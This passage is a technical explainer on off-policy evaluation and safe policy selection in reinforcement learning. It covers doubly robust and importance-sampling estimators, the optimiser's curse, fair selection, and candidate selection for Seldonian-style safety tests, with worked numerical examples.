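A *model-based* estimate uses the log to learn how situations and actions lead to rewards, then calculates what the new policy would earn according to that model. In a single-step problem, the model is a function q̂(s, a) that predicts the reward for action a in situation s. The estimate averages these predictions over the logged situations, using the new policy's action probabilities:

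$$\text{DM}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_i)\,\hat q(s_i,a)$$

(DM stands for "direct method".) There are no importance weights, so the variance is usually low, but any error in the model goes straight into the estimate. A *doubly robust* estimate (DR) corrects the model with the weighted gaps between actual and predicted rewards:

$$\text{DR}=\text{DM}+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\big(r_i-\hat q(s_i,a_i)\big)$$

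Suppose a model predicts a reward of 0.5 for a, which is correct, and 0.8 for b, which is 0.2 too low. The model-based estimate of the new policy's value is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77, and collecting more data doesn't change it unless the model improves. The doubly robust estimate starts from 0.77 and adds 4.5 × 0.2 / 10 = 0.09 for each b in a log of ten. It is 0.86 with one b, the correct 0.95 with two, and 1.13 with four. Its typical error is 0.11, smaller than that of either kind of importance sampling in the same example, because the large weights multiply a gap of 0.2 instead of the full reward of 1.

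*Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) explains that the correction in a doubly robust estimate cancels the model's error on average if the action probabilities are right and the model comes from separate data. But if no logged action matches what the new policy would have done, the estimate is just the model's prediction. The estimate is called "doubly robust" because it remains consistent if either the model or the action probabilities are correct, as *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) describes.

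*Fitted Q-evaluation* is a common alternative for longer sequences and needs no model of the environment. It learns to predict the total future reward of each action under a given policy by fitting each prediction to the next reward plus the prediction for the following step. *DT²* (2026) uses it to rank policies and argues that its errors tend to cancel when one policy's estimate is subtracted from another's, so the ranking can be right even when the values are wrong. But fitted Q-evaluation has to learn a new function for every policy, which is slow in a search over thousands of candidates, whereas importance sampling only reweights the same log.

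### Which estimators rank policies well

A selection objective should be judged on how well it ranks policies, but most comparisons of estimators measure their error. *STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025) reports both error and ranking on five simulated control tasks, three of them with walking or hopping robots. Rank correlation is 1 if the estimated order of the policies matches the true order and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Regret is the gap in normalised return between the policy with the best estimate and the policy that was actually best. The table averages the results over the five tasks.

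| Estimator | Rank correlation | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| STITCH-OPE | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Step-by-step model of the environment | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Doubly robust | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Importance sampling | 0.19 | 0.25 |

STITCH-OPE trains a diffusion model, a type of generator often used to make images, on short pieces of logged trajectories. It then steers the model towards the new policy's behaviour and joins the pieces it generates into full trajectories.

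A smaller error did not always mean a better ranking. On the acrobot task, swinging up a two-jointed arm, fitted Q-evaluation had a larger error than importance sampling but a better rank correlation (0.75 against 0.52), as one would expect if errors cancel between policies. They do not always cancel, and on the half-cheetah robot the rank correlation of fitted Q-evaluation was −0.03. The results of importance sampling also varied widely. It picked almost the best policy on acrobot, but on the pendulum task it ranked the policies largely backwards and had a regret of 0.98.

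Importance sampling multiplies a probability ratio for every step, and these tasks run for 196 to 768 steps, so the product is extremely noisy. It should do better on a sequence of ten or twenty advertisements.

*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) studied single-step rules for choosing which customers should get a marketing offer when the budget covers only some of them. On data with known true values, the typical relative error was 2.9% for the model-based estimate, 3.0% for doubly robust, 4.2% for weighted importance sampling and 5.7% for ordinary importance sampling. With one step, CWPDIS is the same as weighted importance sampling.

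Li also counted how often the top-scoring policy was actually the best. With three policies and a shared log that favoured one of them, the model-based estimate picked the best policy 68% of the time and ordinary importance sampling 57%. With seven policies, these figures fell to 34% and 32%, compared with about 15% for guessing. The model-based estimate's wrong picks were also slightly worse on average than those of importance sampling.

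The near-tie may be partly due to how Li identified the best rule. For the real marketing trials, the "true" values were importance-weighted estimates from the same data, so they shared some of the noise in the scores being tested. On data with exact true values, the model-based estimate was ahead by 26 to 31 percentage points when the shared log did not favour any candidate.

That lead depends on a good model. When Li used a cruder model on a synthetic dataset with non-linear effects, the model-based error rose from 3.6% to 9.9%, worse than the 5.8% for ordinary importance sampling. The doubly robust error rose only from 3.7% to 4.9%. When Li estimated the old policy's action probabilities from the data, the doubly robust error barely changed, while the error of ordinary importance sampling at least roughly doubled. A doubly robust score is therefore the safer default for single-step choices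 when a company doubts its model. If the company also has to estimate the action probabilities, it can still rank policies by that score, but its safety test loses the exact guarantee, which requires the true probabilities.

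## How a noisy estimate picks the wrong policy

Even the estimators that did best in these comparisons often ranked a worse policy first. A company can miss a better policy in three ways. The best policy may fail certification because the log contains too little data about it. The selection objective may rank a worse certified policy above a better one. Or no policy may pass, so the old one stays in use.

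Suppose the old advertising policy earns 0.0765 clicks per visitor, and three proposals would truly earn 0.100, 0.090 and 0.080. The company can certify only the last two, and g ranks the 0.080 policy first. The company then gives up 0.010 clicks because it could not certify the best proposal, and another 0.010 because g misranked the other two. With a smaller log, all three might fail the test, and keeping the old policy would cost 0.0235 clicks. If π\* is the best policy of all, π° the best certified policy and π′ the policy returned, the total loss is

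$$\rho(\pi^*)-\rho(\pi')=\underbrace{\rho(\pi^*)-\rho(\pi^\circ)}_{\text{certification}}+\underbrace{\rho(\pi^\circ)-\rho(\pi')}_{\text{misranking}}$$

Only the misranking term depends directly on g. (In the two-step algorithm, g ranks all the policies in the search before any of them faces the test. The bound below then applies to every policy in the search.)

### A bound on the cost of misranking

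Suppose that g is within ε of the true expected return for every certified policy, and write e(π) = g(π) − ρ(π) for the error. Replacing each ρ by g − e gives

$$\rho(\pi^\circ)-\rho(\pi')=\big[g(\pi^\circ)-g(\pi')\big]+e(\pi')-e(\pi^\circ)\le e(\pi')-e(\pi^\circ)\le 2\varepsilon$$

The bracket is never positive, because π′ has the highest score. Each error is at most ε in size, so the two errors differ by at most 2ε. Malmir and colleagues prove the same bound for estimates from a reward model.

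The bound cannot be improved in general. With ε = 0.003 clicks, g could underestimate a policy whose true value is 0.086 by 0.003 and overestimate one whose true value is 0.080 by the same amount. Both would then score 0.083, and breaking the tie the wrong way would lose the full 0.006 that the bound allows. An error shared by every policy causes no loss, because it cancels in the middle step of the proof.

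Accurate estimates are therefore enough for good selection. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) proves that in the worst case selection is as hard as evaluation, even though it only has to find the best policy. This is because a method that reliably picks the better of two policies can also measure a policy's value. One can compare the policy with an artificial alternative whose value is known, then raise that value if the policy wins and lower it if the policy loses. Ten such comparisons narrow the policy's value to about a thousandth of its possible range.

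Selection can therefore need exponentially many logged runs, just as evaluation can. With two actions and 20 steps, the number of runs needed in the worst case scales as 2¹⁹ (about 524,000) divided by the square of the tolerated loss. Selection is much easier in some cases, such as when all the candidates are equally good. Any choice is then correct, although estimating their common value may still be hard.

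### Policies far from the log

The ε in the bound has to cover the worst-estimated policy in the set, which is usually one that behaves very differently from the old policy. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) showed in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that evaluating such a policy reliably takes roughly e^L logged runs, with either ordinary or weighted importance sampling. Here L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln w(τ) over the runs that the new policy would produce.

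In the earlier example, the old policy shows advertisement b with probability 0.2 at each step. If a new policy raises this to 0.3, L is 0.56 over 20 steps and e^L is about 2, so the difference between the policies matters little. If a new policy raises it to 0.9, e^L is about 95,000 over 10 steps and 9 billion over 20. The theorem gives these numbers only to within a factor that grows with the number of steps, but no such factor would make 9 billion practical. If a search includes both new policies, the one that raises the probability to 0.9 determines ε.

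Importance sampling usually scores a distant policy too low, but simple averages can score an option too high. As *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, picking the option with the highest average can fail no matter how large the log is, if it contains very few trials of some options. An advertisement shown once and clicked once has an estimated click rate of 100%, however many times the other advertisements are shown.

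Subtracting a margin from each policy's estimate can correct for this. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) shows that if each margin is at least as large as the error in its policy's estimate, the loss depends only on the best policy's margin, no matter how poorly the log covers the other policies.

### The optimiser's curse

An estimation error that raises a policy's score also makes that policy more likely to be chosen. Smith and Winkler (2006) proved in *The Optimizer's Curse* that even when every estimate is unbiased, the highest estimate overstates its option's true value on average.

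Suppose policy A truly earns 0.086 clicks and policy B 0.080. Each estimate is equally likely to be 0.010 too high or 0.010 too low, independently of the other, so the four combinations of errors are equally likely.

| Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Winner | Error in the winner's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.096 | 0.090 | A | +0.010 |
| 0.096 | 0.070 | A | +0.010 |
| 0.076 | 0.090 | B | +0.010 |
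| 0.076 | 0.070 | A | −0.010 |

The chosen policy's estimate is 0.005 too high on average, although neither policy's estimate is biased. B has the higher estimate a quarter of the time, and choosing it loses 0.006 clicks each time, or 0.0015 on average across all choices. If the two errors always had the same sign, A would always be chosen and the average overstatement would be zero. Smith and Winkler expected estimates to be positively correlated in practice, since they often share inputs, and positive correlation reduces the overstatement.

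Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof of the general result. In the notation used here,

$$g(\pi')-\rho(\pi')\;\ge\;g(\pi')-\rho(\pi^\circ)\;\ge\;g(\pi^\circ)-\rho(\pi^\circ)$$

The first inequality holds because π° has the highest true value, and the second because π′ has the highest score. If g is unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side and the middle expression both average at least zero. For the middle expression, this means the winning score is on average at least as high as the true value of the best policy available.

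When the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the highest estimate overstates the true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. The overstatement keeps growing, but more and more slowly, as a search covers more policies.

A large overstatement does not imply a large loss. With three equally good policies the overstatement is 0.85, but no choice among them can be wrong. When their true values are one standard deviation apart, the overstatement falls to 0.54, while a worse policy wins 27% of the time and costs at least one standard deviation whenever it does. At two standard deviations apart, the overstatement is 0.21 and a worse policy wins 8% of the time. (The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 for these two overstatements. The larger figures come from Smith and Winkler's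 2007 correction, which traces the mistake to an error in their simulation.)

Much recent work on this problem tries to correct the winner's estimate. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares several such methods and finds that the best one depends on how similar the options are. But *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that these corrections cannot produce a better policy if the chosen one is ineffective. In the table above, subtracting 0.005 from the winning estimate removes the average overstatement, but B still wins a quarter of the time. The correction is also of little use in the split-and-test algorithm, because the safety test doesn't use the winning score.

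### When the worse policy usually wins

In that example, the better policy at least wins more often than it loses. Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, showed that importance sampling cannot guarantee even this. They call a selection method *fair* if, whenever it returns a policy, it is at least as likely to return the best one as any other. (This has nothing to do with fairness between groups of people.)

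The simplest example has two actions, worth 0.1 and 1. The old policy takes the better action 10% of the time and the new policy always takes it, so their true values are 0.19 and 1. With one logged run, there is a 90% chance that the old policy took the worse action. In that case, importance sampling scores the new policy at 0 and the old one at 0.1. The method is still unfair with six runs but fair with seven. If the old policy took the better action less often, the new policy would have a larger advantage, but importance sampling would need more data to detect it.

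Direct trials of both policies can be unfair too. A policy that earns 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing is better on average than one that always earns 0.2, but looks worse in 70% of single trials. Importance sampling can be much worse. Doroudi and colleagues describe a task with 50 steps and two actions, in which only one sequence of actions is valuable and the old policy chooses at random. In that task, importance sampling needs more than 10¹⁴ logged runs to become fair.

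Doroudi and colleagues attribute this to skew in the estimates. When a policy differs greatly from the one that generated the logs, its estimated value is too low on most logs, and rare, enormous overestimates bring the average back up.

The second example is a chain of ten states, with runs of 200 steps. Moving left earns 1 and returns to the first state. Moving right earns nothing until the last state, where every move to the right earns 10. The old policy moves left or right with equal probability. There are two new policies, a short-sighted one that moves left 99% of the time and a far-sighted one that moves right 99% of the time. For runs that start in the first state, the true value is about 198 for the short-sighted policy and 1,730 for the far-sighted one.

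With 1,000 logged runs, ordinary importance sampling selected the short-sighted policy about 60% of the time, and weighted importance sampling about 95%. Distance from the old policy cannot explain this result, because both candidate policies have the same distribution of importance weights.

The weights explain why the two estimators differ. For the short-sighted policy, each additional left move multiplies a run's weight by 99, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the few runs with the most left moves. In 1,000 runs, the highest count is typically a little over 120 out of 200. The estimate for the far-sighted policy depends in the same way on the runs with the most right moves. Ordinary importance sampling mainly compares the largest weights for each policy, so its choice is close to a coin toss. Weighted importance sampling divides the weights out and compares the returns of these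 same runs. A run with 120 left moves earns at least 120, whereas a run with 120 right moves earns 80 from its left moves and usually little more, because it rarely makes enough right moves in a row to reach the last state. Weighted importance sampling is therefore less noisy, but it consistently makes the mistake of ranking the short-sighted policy higher.

The log contains enough information to rank the policies correctly. In 1,000 runs, the reward of 10 should appear nearly 200 times. Doroudi and colleagues note that this pattern would be easy to capture with a model or to see at a glance. Importance sampling misses it because the method assumes almost nothing about how the environment works.

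**Runs of different lengths.** In the third example, half of the runs last 2 steps and half last 80, whatever the policy does. Action X earns 1 per step only in short runs, and action Y earns 1 per step only in long runs. The old policy again chooses at random. One new policy takes X 99% of the time and the other takes Y 99% of the time. The table gives the median estimates from 100 simulations.

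| Policy | Direct trials | Ordinary | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly X | 1.39 | 0.98 | 1.98 |
| Mostly Y | 39.52 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

Both estimators reverse the order of the policies. A long run's weight is the product of 80 probability ratios, so almost every long run in the log gets a negligible weight, and the estimates reflect only the short runs. Weighted importance sampling roughly doubles the ordinary estimates because half of the runs add almost nothing to the sum of the weights. The sample size is 1,000 in the paper's text but 100 in the table's caption, and the abridged 2018 version repeats this discrepancy. It makes little practical difference, since the long runs would need a sample of around 10²² by Chatterjee and Diaconis's formula.

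Run length often depends on the policy in practice. Doroudi and colleagues mention students who quit an educational game and users who leave a conversation. A bad policy shortens runs by driving people away sooner, and importance sampling favours policies with short runs.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

Doroudi and colleagues also give a condition under which importance sampling is certain to be fair. For two policies with largest possible weights w₁ and w₂ and largest possible returns V₁ and V₂, it is enough that

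$$w_1V_1+w_2V_2\;\le\;|\rho(\pi_1)-\rho(\pi_2)|\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\ln 2}}$$

The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to the difference between the two policies' weighted returns in each run. This difference has a range of w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. The condition ensures that the probability of the average difference having the wrong sign is at most one half.

In the single-step advertising example, the old policy earns 24 clicks per 1,000 visitors and the new one earns 38, a gap of 0.014 clicks per visitor. The largest importance weight is 4.5 for the new policy and 1 for the old one. With these values, the condition requires about 53,000 visitors to guarantee that the better policy is chosen at least half the time. Over ten steps, the largest weight is 3.4 million, and with the same gap in returns the condition requires about 2 × 10¹⁶ runs. Importance sampling may well be fair with much less data, because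 Hoeffding's inequality is very loose.

The gap between the policies is also unknown, so the user has to guess it. The algorithm returns the policy with the higher estimate if the condition holds for the guess, and otherwise returns "No Fair Comparison". The guess must be no larger than the true gap, so a user who guesses 0.01 accepts that the choice may be unfair when the policies differ by less than that. The 2017 paper reverses the inequality between the guess and the true gap, and the 2018 version corrects it in only one of two places.

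A second algorithm, which needs no guess, returns a policy only if that policy's estimate exceeds the other's by a margin that depends on n and the largest weights. This keeps the probability of returning the worse policy to at most δ. Doroudi and colleagues call this property safety, and note that a safe algorithm can still be unfair, because it may return the worse policy more often than the better one as long as it seldom returns either. For more than two policies, they compare pairs and divide the permitted error among the comparisons.

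They also consider defining the better policy as the one more likely to win an A/B test of a given size. This definition can produce a circle of three policies, each of which beats the next with probability 0.618. Returning a policy only when its chance of winning is at least 0.75 rules out such circles.

Because these guarantees need so much data, Doroudi and colleagues propose a practical estimator for runs of different lengths, *per-horizon weighted importance sampling* (PHWIS). It groups the logged runs by length, computes a weighted importance sampling estimate within each group, and combines the results:

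$$\text{PHWIS}=\sum_{l}W_l\,\frac{\sum_{i:\,T_i=l}w_iR_i}{\sum_{i:\,T_i=l}w_i}$$

Here T_i is the length of run i, R_i is its total reward, and W_l is the importance given to length l. Long runs are now weighted only against other long runs. When W_l was the share of logged runs with length l, PHWIS always agreed with direct trials in the example above, for every length of the long runs tested. Ordinary and weighted importance sampling already ranked the wrong policy higher when the long runs lasted 20 steps.

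The shares in the log are wrong if the policy affects run length, and nobody knows the right shares for a policy that has never run. Doroudi and colleagues approximate them by replacing each run's weight with its T_i-th root, which makes the weights of long and short runs comparable. They tested this on a task where one policy's runs last about 100 steps and earn 1 per step, while the other's last about 20 steps and earn r per step, so the policies are equally good at r = 5. The approximation usually led to the correct choice, but it sometimes led to the wrong one at r = 3 and was unfair at r = 4, where the better policy earns about a quarter more.

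PHWIS has no guarantee, and it corrects only for differences in run length. In the ten-state chain every run has 200 steps, so all the runs fall into one group and PHWIS reduces to the weighted estimator that chose wrongly 95% of the time.

### Losses that the safety test cannot detect

In the ten-state chain, the old policy earns about 102 per run. If the company uses that as its baseline, the short-sighted policy is good because it earns 198, and a test that certifies it is correct. The company still gives up more than 1,500 per run. The test does not detect this loss because it compares one policy with the baseline and does not evaluate the policies that g ranked lower. Running the short-sighted policy would not reveal the loss either, since its results would be nearly twice the old ones.

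In the example with different run lengths, the old policy earns 20.5, so the policy chosen using g, worth 1.39, is far below the baseline. At δ = 0.05, a valid test rejects it at least 95% of the time, and the company then keeps the old policy. This avoids a large loss, but the company can't tell from the message No Solution Found that one of the candidates was worth nearly twice as much as the old policy.

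Diagnostics computed from the log are of limited help. A common one is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², which equals n if all the weights are equal and falls towards 1 if a single run dominates. Li found this measure useful for comparing the risk of error between logs, but weak at ranking candidate policies within one log. It could not distinguish the two policies in the chain, because their weights have the same distribution.

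An estimator with a small average error can also pick the wrong policy. Malmir and colleagues tested estimators on five ranking policies that had each served live traffic at Meta, so their true click rates were known. Importance weighting, with weights estimated by a classifier, had an average error of 4.1%, compared with 11.6% for a reward model trained to suit the candidate policies. But importance weighting picked the best policy in only 24% of 50 subsamples, hardly better than guessing, while the reward model did so in 40%. A doubly robust estimate using that reward model had an average error of 2.0% and picked the best policy in 44%. The policies were nearly tied, and the reward model's top two swapped places in 24 of the 50 subsamples. Malmir and colleagues conclude that policies this close should be compared in an A/B test.

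Liu and colleagues found selection just as hard on two Atari games, where neither fitted Q-evaluation nor their own method consistently beat a random choice. When fitted Q-evaluation failed in simpler control tasks, it had often greatly overestimated one candidate. They had more success using it only to shortlist ten policies and then choosing among those by *Bellman error*, which measures how inconsistent a policy's predicted values are with the rewards and predictions one step later. This helps when a good policy is near the top of the ranking but not first. Choosing an evaluation method is also a selection problem, because the alternatives to importance sampling have settings that need tuning (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*).

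Agreement between estimators can also mislead. *JUBILEE* (Prado, de Jesus and colleagues, 2026) simulated debt collection in which the old policy contacted difficult borrowers more often, for reasons missing from the log. Field visits therefore looked less effective than they were. Several estimators agreed closely, and all underestimated the field-visit policy by about a fifth. This policy was the worst candidate on a score that counted the discounts initially offered to borrowers, so the error did not change the choice. But it was the best candidate when measured by cash collected, and the estimators failed to pick it in nearly every run. Estimates based only on decisions that the old policy had made at random avoided the error, but their confidence intervals were about three times as wide, so it was often unclear which policy was best.

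## Choosing a candidate that is likely to pass the safety test

The two-step algorithm tests only one candidate and keeps the old policy if that candidate fails. So even if the selection objective ranked every policy by its true expected return, the top-ranked policy could be the wrong one to test, because a lower-ranked policy might be more likely to pass.

Suppose the old policy earns 0.50 and the company uses that as its baseline. Candidate A has an expected return of 0.70 but would pass the test only 40% of the time. Candidate B has an expected return of 0.62 and would pass 95% of the time. Submitting A yields 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.58 on average, while submitting B yields 0.95 × 0.62 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.614. When the old policy earns exactly the baseline, the ideal score for a candidate is

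$$\rho_-+\Pr(\pi\text{ passes})\,\big(\rho(\pi)-\rho_-\big)$$

By this score, A would have to pass at least 57% of the time to be as good a choice as B.

The chance of passing depends on how noisy a candidate's weighted returns are and on how many trajectories the test set contains. If the weighted returns had a standard deviation of 4.06 for A and 1.03 for B, then with the t-test bound and 800 test trajectories, A would pass 40% of the time and B 95%. With 1,600 trajectories, A would pass 63% of the time and B almost always. A would then be the better choice, at 0.625 against 0.620, so the right candidate depends on the size of the test set as well as on the policies.

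Thomas argues that standard learning algorithms are a poor source of candidates because the policies they predict to have high returns often don't have high lower bounds. A company that will only deploy a policy with a high enough lower bound should consider both the predicted return and the lower bound when searching for one.

### Predicting the result of the test

The search in the 2015 algorithm maximises an objective that Thomas and colleagues call f:

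$$f(\pi)=\begin{cases}g(\pi\mid D_{\text{train}})&\text{if }\hat L_m(\pi)\ge\rho_-\\[2pt]\hat L_m(\pi)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here L̂_m(π) is a prediction, made from the training set, of the lower bound that the m trajectories in the test set will give. Among the policies predicted to pass, the search picks the one with the highest g. If it finds none, it picks the policy with the highest predicted bound.

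For the t-test, the prediction is

$$\hat L_m=\bar X_{\text{train}}-\frac{\hat\sigma_{\text{train}}}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$$

The average and standard deviation come from the training set, but m is the size of the test set. Suppose the log has 1,000 trajectories, 200 for training and 800 for testing, and the training set gives the correct averages and standard deviations for A and B. The predicted bounds are then 0.464 for A and 0.560 for B. The value of f is 0.464 for A and about 0.62, the estimated return, for B, so B goes to the test. If m were 200 instead of 800, B's predicted bound would be 0.4996, and B would also be predicted to fail.

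The bootstrap version draws m weighted returns from the training set each time, instead of as many as the training set contains. The exact version is

$$\hat L_m=\bar Y-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(m-1)}-s_Y\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

where Ȳ and s_Y are the average and standard deviation of the weighted returns after capping them at c. A low cap removes more of the average, while a high cap makes the middle term larger. With δ = 0.05 and m = 800, the middle term is about 0.011c, so a cap of 20 costs 0.22. This is more than the whole gap of 0.12 between B and the baseline. The algorithm sets aside a twentieth of the weighted returns to choose c and computes the bound from the rest.

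Thomas and colleagues maximised f with CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimiser that tries random settings of a policy's parameters and gradually concentrates its search around the best ones. It needs only the value of f for each policy it tries, so it works despite the jump in f at the baseline. But it has to evaluate a great many policies and compute a predicted bound for each.

### Why candidates predicted to pass still fail

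Thomas's dissertation ends with a list of design choices that others might improve, including how to choose the candidate policy. In some preliminary tests, the search often returned a policy that was predicted to pass the safety test but then failed it.

One problem is that f scores a policy as if it were certain to pass once its predicted bound reaches the baseline. Take a policy C with an expected return of 0.68 and a predicted bound of exactly 0.50. Even if the training set gave the right average and standard deviation, the actual bound would fall below 0.50 in about half of all test sets. Submitting C therefore yields about 0.59 on average, less than B's 0.614. But f scores C at about 0.68 and B at about 0.62, so the search selects C for the test. When policies with higher returns also have noisier estimates, the search will tend to choose policies close to this threshold.

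Thomas and colleagues found that with few trajectories, the search also tends to overfit, picking a policy that looks exceptionally good on the training set and seems certain to pass the safety test, but fails on the test set.

As an extreme example, suppose a log contains 50 runs of ten steps each, and the old policy chose between two actions at random at every step. Ten runs go into the training set, and the best of them has a return of 0.9. A new policy that repeats the ten actions of that run gives it a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and the other nine a weight of zero, assuming that none of them has the same actions. Weighted importance sampling then estimates the new policy's return as 0.9. No policy can get a higher estimate, because the estimate is a weighted average of the returns in the training set.

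The predicted bound is too high to reveal the problem. The ten weighted returns have an average of 92 and a standard deviation of 291. For 40 test trajectories, the t-test formula gives a lower bound of about 14.5, although no policy can earn more than 1. If repeating the ten actions always gave the same result, the true average would be 0.9 and the true standard deviation about 29. The lucky run has inflated the average a hundredfold but the standard deviation only tenfold. After the standard deviation is divided by the square root of 40, the margin subtracted from the average is too small to compensate.

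The chance that any of the 40 test runs contains the same ten actions is only 4%, and one such run would not be enough to pass. The candidate will therefore almost certainly fail, even if copying the best run is a good policy. Rejecting it is correct, because the log contains no reliable evidence for this policy. But the company will have used its only test, and a more modest change might have passed.

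### Staying close to the old policy

Thomas and colleagues limit overfitting by restricting the search to mixtures of the initial policy π₀ and a new policy π:

$$\mu_\alpha(a\mid s)=\alpha\,\pi(a\mid s)+(1-\alpha)\,\pi_0(a\mid s)$$

The mixture is the initial policy when α = 0 and the new policy, π, when α = 1. If α is 0.5 and the initial policy takes an action with probability 0.4, the mixture takes it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7, whatever π is.

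This also limits the importance weights. In the ten-step example, a mixture with α = 0.5 can take each of the copied actions with probability at most 0.75, so the largest weight is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, instead of 1,024. With α = 0.1, it is about 2.6. No single run can then dominate the estimate, and most of the test runs carry some information about the candidate. But a small α also rules out any policy that is much better because it behaves very differently.

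The algorithm chooses α by *k-fold cross-validation*, a standard way of checking a model on data not used to fit it. It divides the training set into k parts. For each α, it searches for the best mixture using all the parts except one, computes f for that mixture on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has been left out once. It then picks the α with the highest average f and uses it to search for the best mixture on the whole training set. Thomas and colleagues used 20 parts, or half the number of training trajectories if that was smaller. Ten trajectories would give five parts of two trajectories each, so the choice of α is very noisy when data are scarce.

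All of this uses only the training set, so the proof that splitting keeps the algorithm safe still applies. The procedure takes more computing time, because every value of α requires a separate search for each part.

### Making the prediction stricter

Later code from the same research group deals with overconfidence more simply. UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* is a tutorial that fits a straight line to data under constraints on the line's errors. It uses the same split into a search and a test. When the objective and the constraints conflict, the tutorial explains, the search tends to be overconfident that its choice will pass, probably because it overfits. The remedy is to double the margin in the prediction while leaving the test itself alone. In the notation used here,

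$$\hat L_m=\bar X_{\text{train}}-2\,\frac{\hat\sigma_{\text{train}}}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$$

The tutorial calls this "a hack", but it makes some sense in terms of the ideal score. If the training set gave the right average and standard deviation, a candidate that only just met the original condition would pass half the time. One that only just met the doubled condition would pass about 95% of the time at δ = 0.05. But the training estimates are noisy too. With 40% of the data for the search and 60% for the test, allowing for this noise reduces the 95% to about 85% for a policy fixed in advance. It would be lower still for a policy chosen by a search, because its estimates are probably too favourable.

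The doubled margin can also be too strict. With 1,600 test trajectories, candidate A is the better choice, but the doubled margin would still exclude it.

The code in UMass Amherst's *Candidate Selection* also changes the other half of f. A candidate predicted to fail scores −100,000 minus the amount by which it misses the constraints. Any candidate predicted to pass therefore scores higher than any predicted to fail, and the deduction steers the search towards passing. The 2015 version does not guarantee that ranking, because g and the predicted bound can come from different estimators. A policy predicted to pass with a bound of 0.51 might have a weighted importance sampling estimate of only 0.48, and would then score lower than a policy predicted to fail with a bound of 0.49.

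The group's later software lets users set the factor instead of fixing it at two. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian Engine documentation* lists functions for assigning "inflation factors" and for estimating the probability that a candidate will pass, which f lacks. Chittepu and colleagues also adjust the search to the test for language models, by altering the harm constraint used in training to allow for the held-out test that follows.

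Even a strict prediction cannot replace the safety test, because it relies on data the search has already exploited. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), give an example from a simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which a policy sets the insulin dose before each meal. One algorithm estimated every policy's return by importance sampling, with a penalty for low blood sugar included in the reward, and returned the policy with the highest estimate. It often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common. An algorithm with a separate safety test never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve the treatment with one to five months of data.

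### How much data to keep for the test

Keeping four fifths of the log for the test, as the 2015 algorithm does, gives a narrower margin and lets more good candidates pass. But it leaves only a fifth for training, which makes g noisier and overfitting more likely.

If a company with 1,000 trajectories moved from this split to equal halves, the noise in its estimates during the search would fall by 37%, but the margin in the test would widen by 26%. Candidate B's chance of passing would drop from 95% to 83%. The change would be worthwhile only if the larger training set led to a candidate good enough to make up for the lower chance of passing.

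Nobody has derived the best way to split the data between the search and the test. Thomas calls the choice of one fifth a heuristic. UMass Amherst's *Safety Test* uses 40% for the search and 60% for the test, but calls this arbitrary and leaves the best split as an open question. An example on Seldonian ML, the toolkit's website, uses the same proportions, although the toolkit also has a function for finding the best fraction to reserve. When effects are small relative to the noise, any split may work badly. *SNPL* (2025) reports that splitting often makes the selection unstable or leaves the test with too little power, and proposes a method that uses all the data for both selection and testing.

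### The 2015 experiments

Thomas and colleagues ran 100 trials of mountain car with each of four log sizes, from 50 to 5,000 trajectories. The exact bound found improvements with 900 trajectories, or with only 400 when the search used cross-validation. With 5,000 trajectories, all three kinds of bound led to an optimal policy.

Thomas's dissertation repeats the comparison with better estimators and adds a simplified maze, where the initial policy has a normalised return of 0.22 and each run lasts at most ten steps. With 50 trajectories, only the combination of the bootstrap and cross-validation changed the policy. With 700, every combination found improvements. Cross-validation helped a lot with the exact bound, but it made the results slightly worse with the bootstrap and 700 trajectories. Thomas saw the same pattern in mountain car and in a simulated advertising problem.

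The likely reason is that overfitting was no longer a problem in those cases. Cross-validation then sometimes chose too small an α and kept the search unnecessarily close to the initial policy. A company with plenty of data and an approximate bound may therefore do better without cross-validation.

For the advertising problem, Thomas says in the dissertation that approximate bounds could improve the policy with as few as 1,000 trajectories, but his plotted results start at 10,000. Those results are averages over only ten trials, and he did not run cross-validation on more than 30,000 trajectories because it took too long. The mountain car results are much stronger evidence about how much data the method needs.

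These demonstrations used small problems and are more than ten years old. They showed that the approach could work with hundreds or thousands of trajectories, while earlier guarantees required far more.

### Improving the policy repeatedly

A company that adopts a better policy can collect data from it and search again. *Daedalus*, the incremental algorithm in the 2015 paper, keeps a list of certified policies, which starts with only the initial policy. In each round, it collects a fixed number of trajectories from the listed policy with the highest g. It adds one fifth of these to the training set and the rest to the test set, then looks for a new candidate and tests it. If the candidate passes and has a higher g than every policy on the list, Daedalus adds it to the list and empties the test set.

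Emptying the test set matters because the test result determines which policy runs next. That policy produces new training data, and the training data determine the next candidate. If the old test trajectories stayed in use, the next candidate would be tested partly on data that had influenced its selection.

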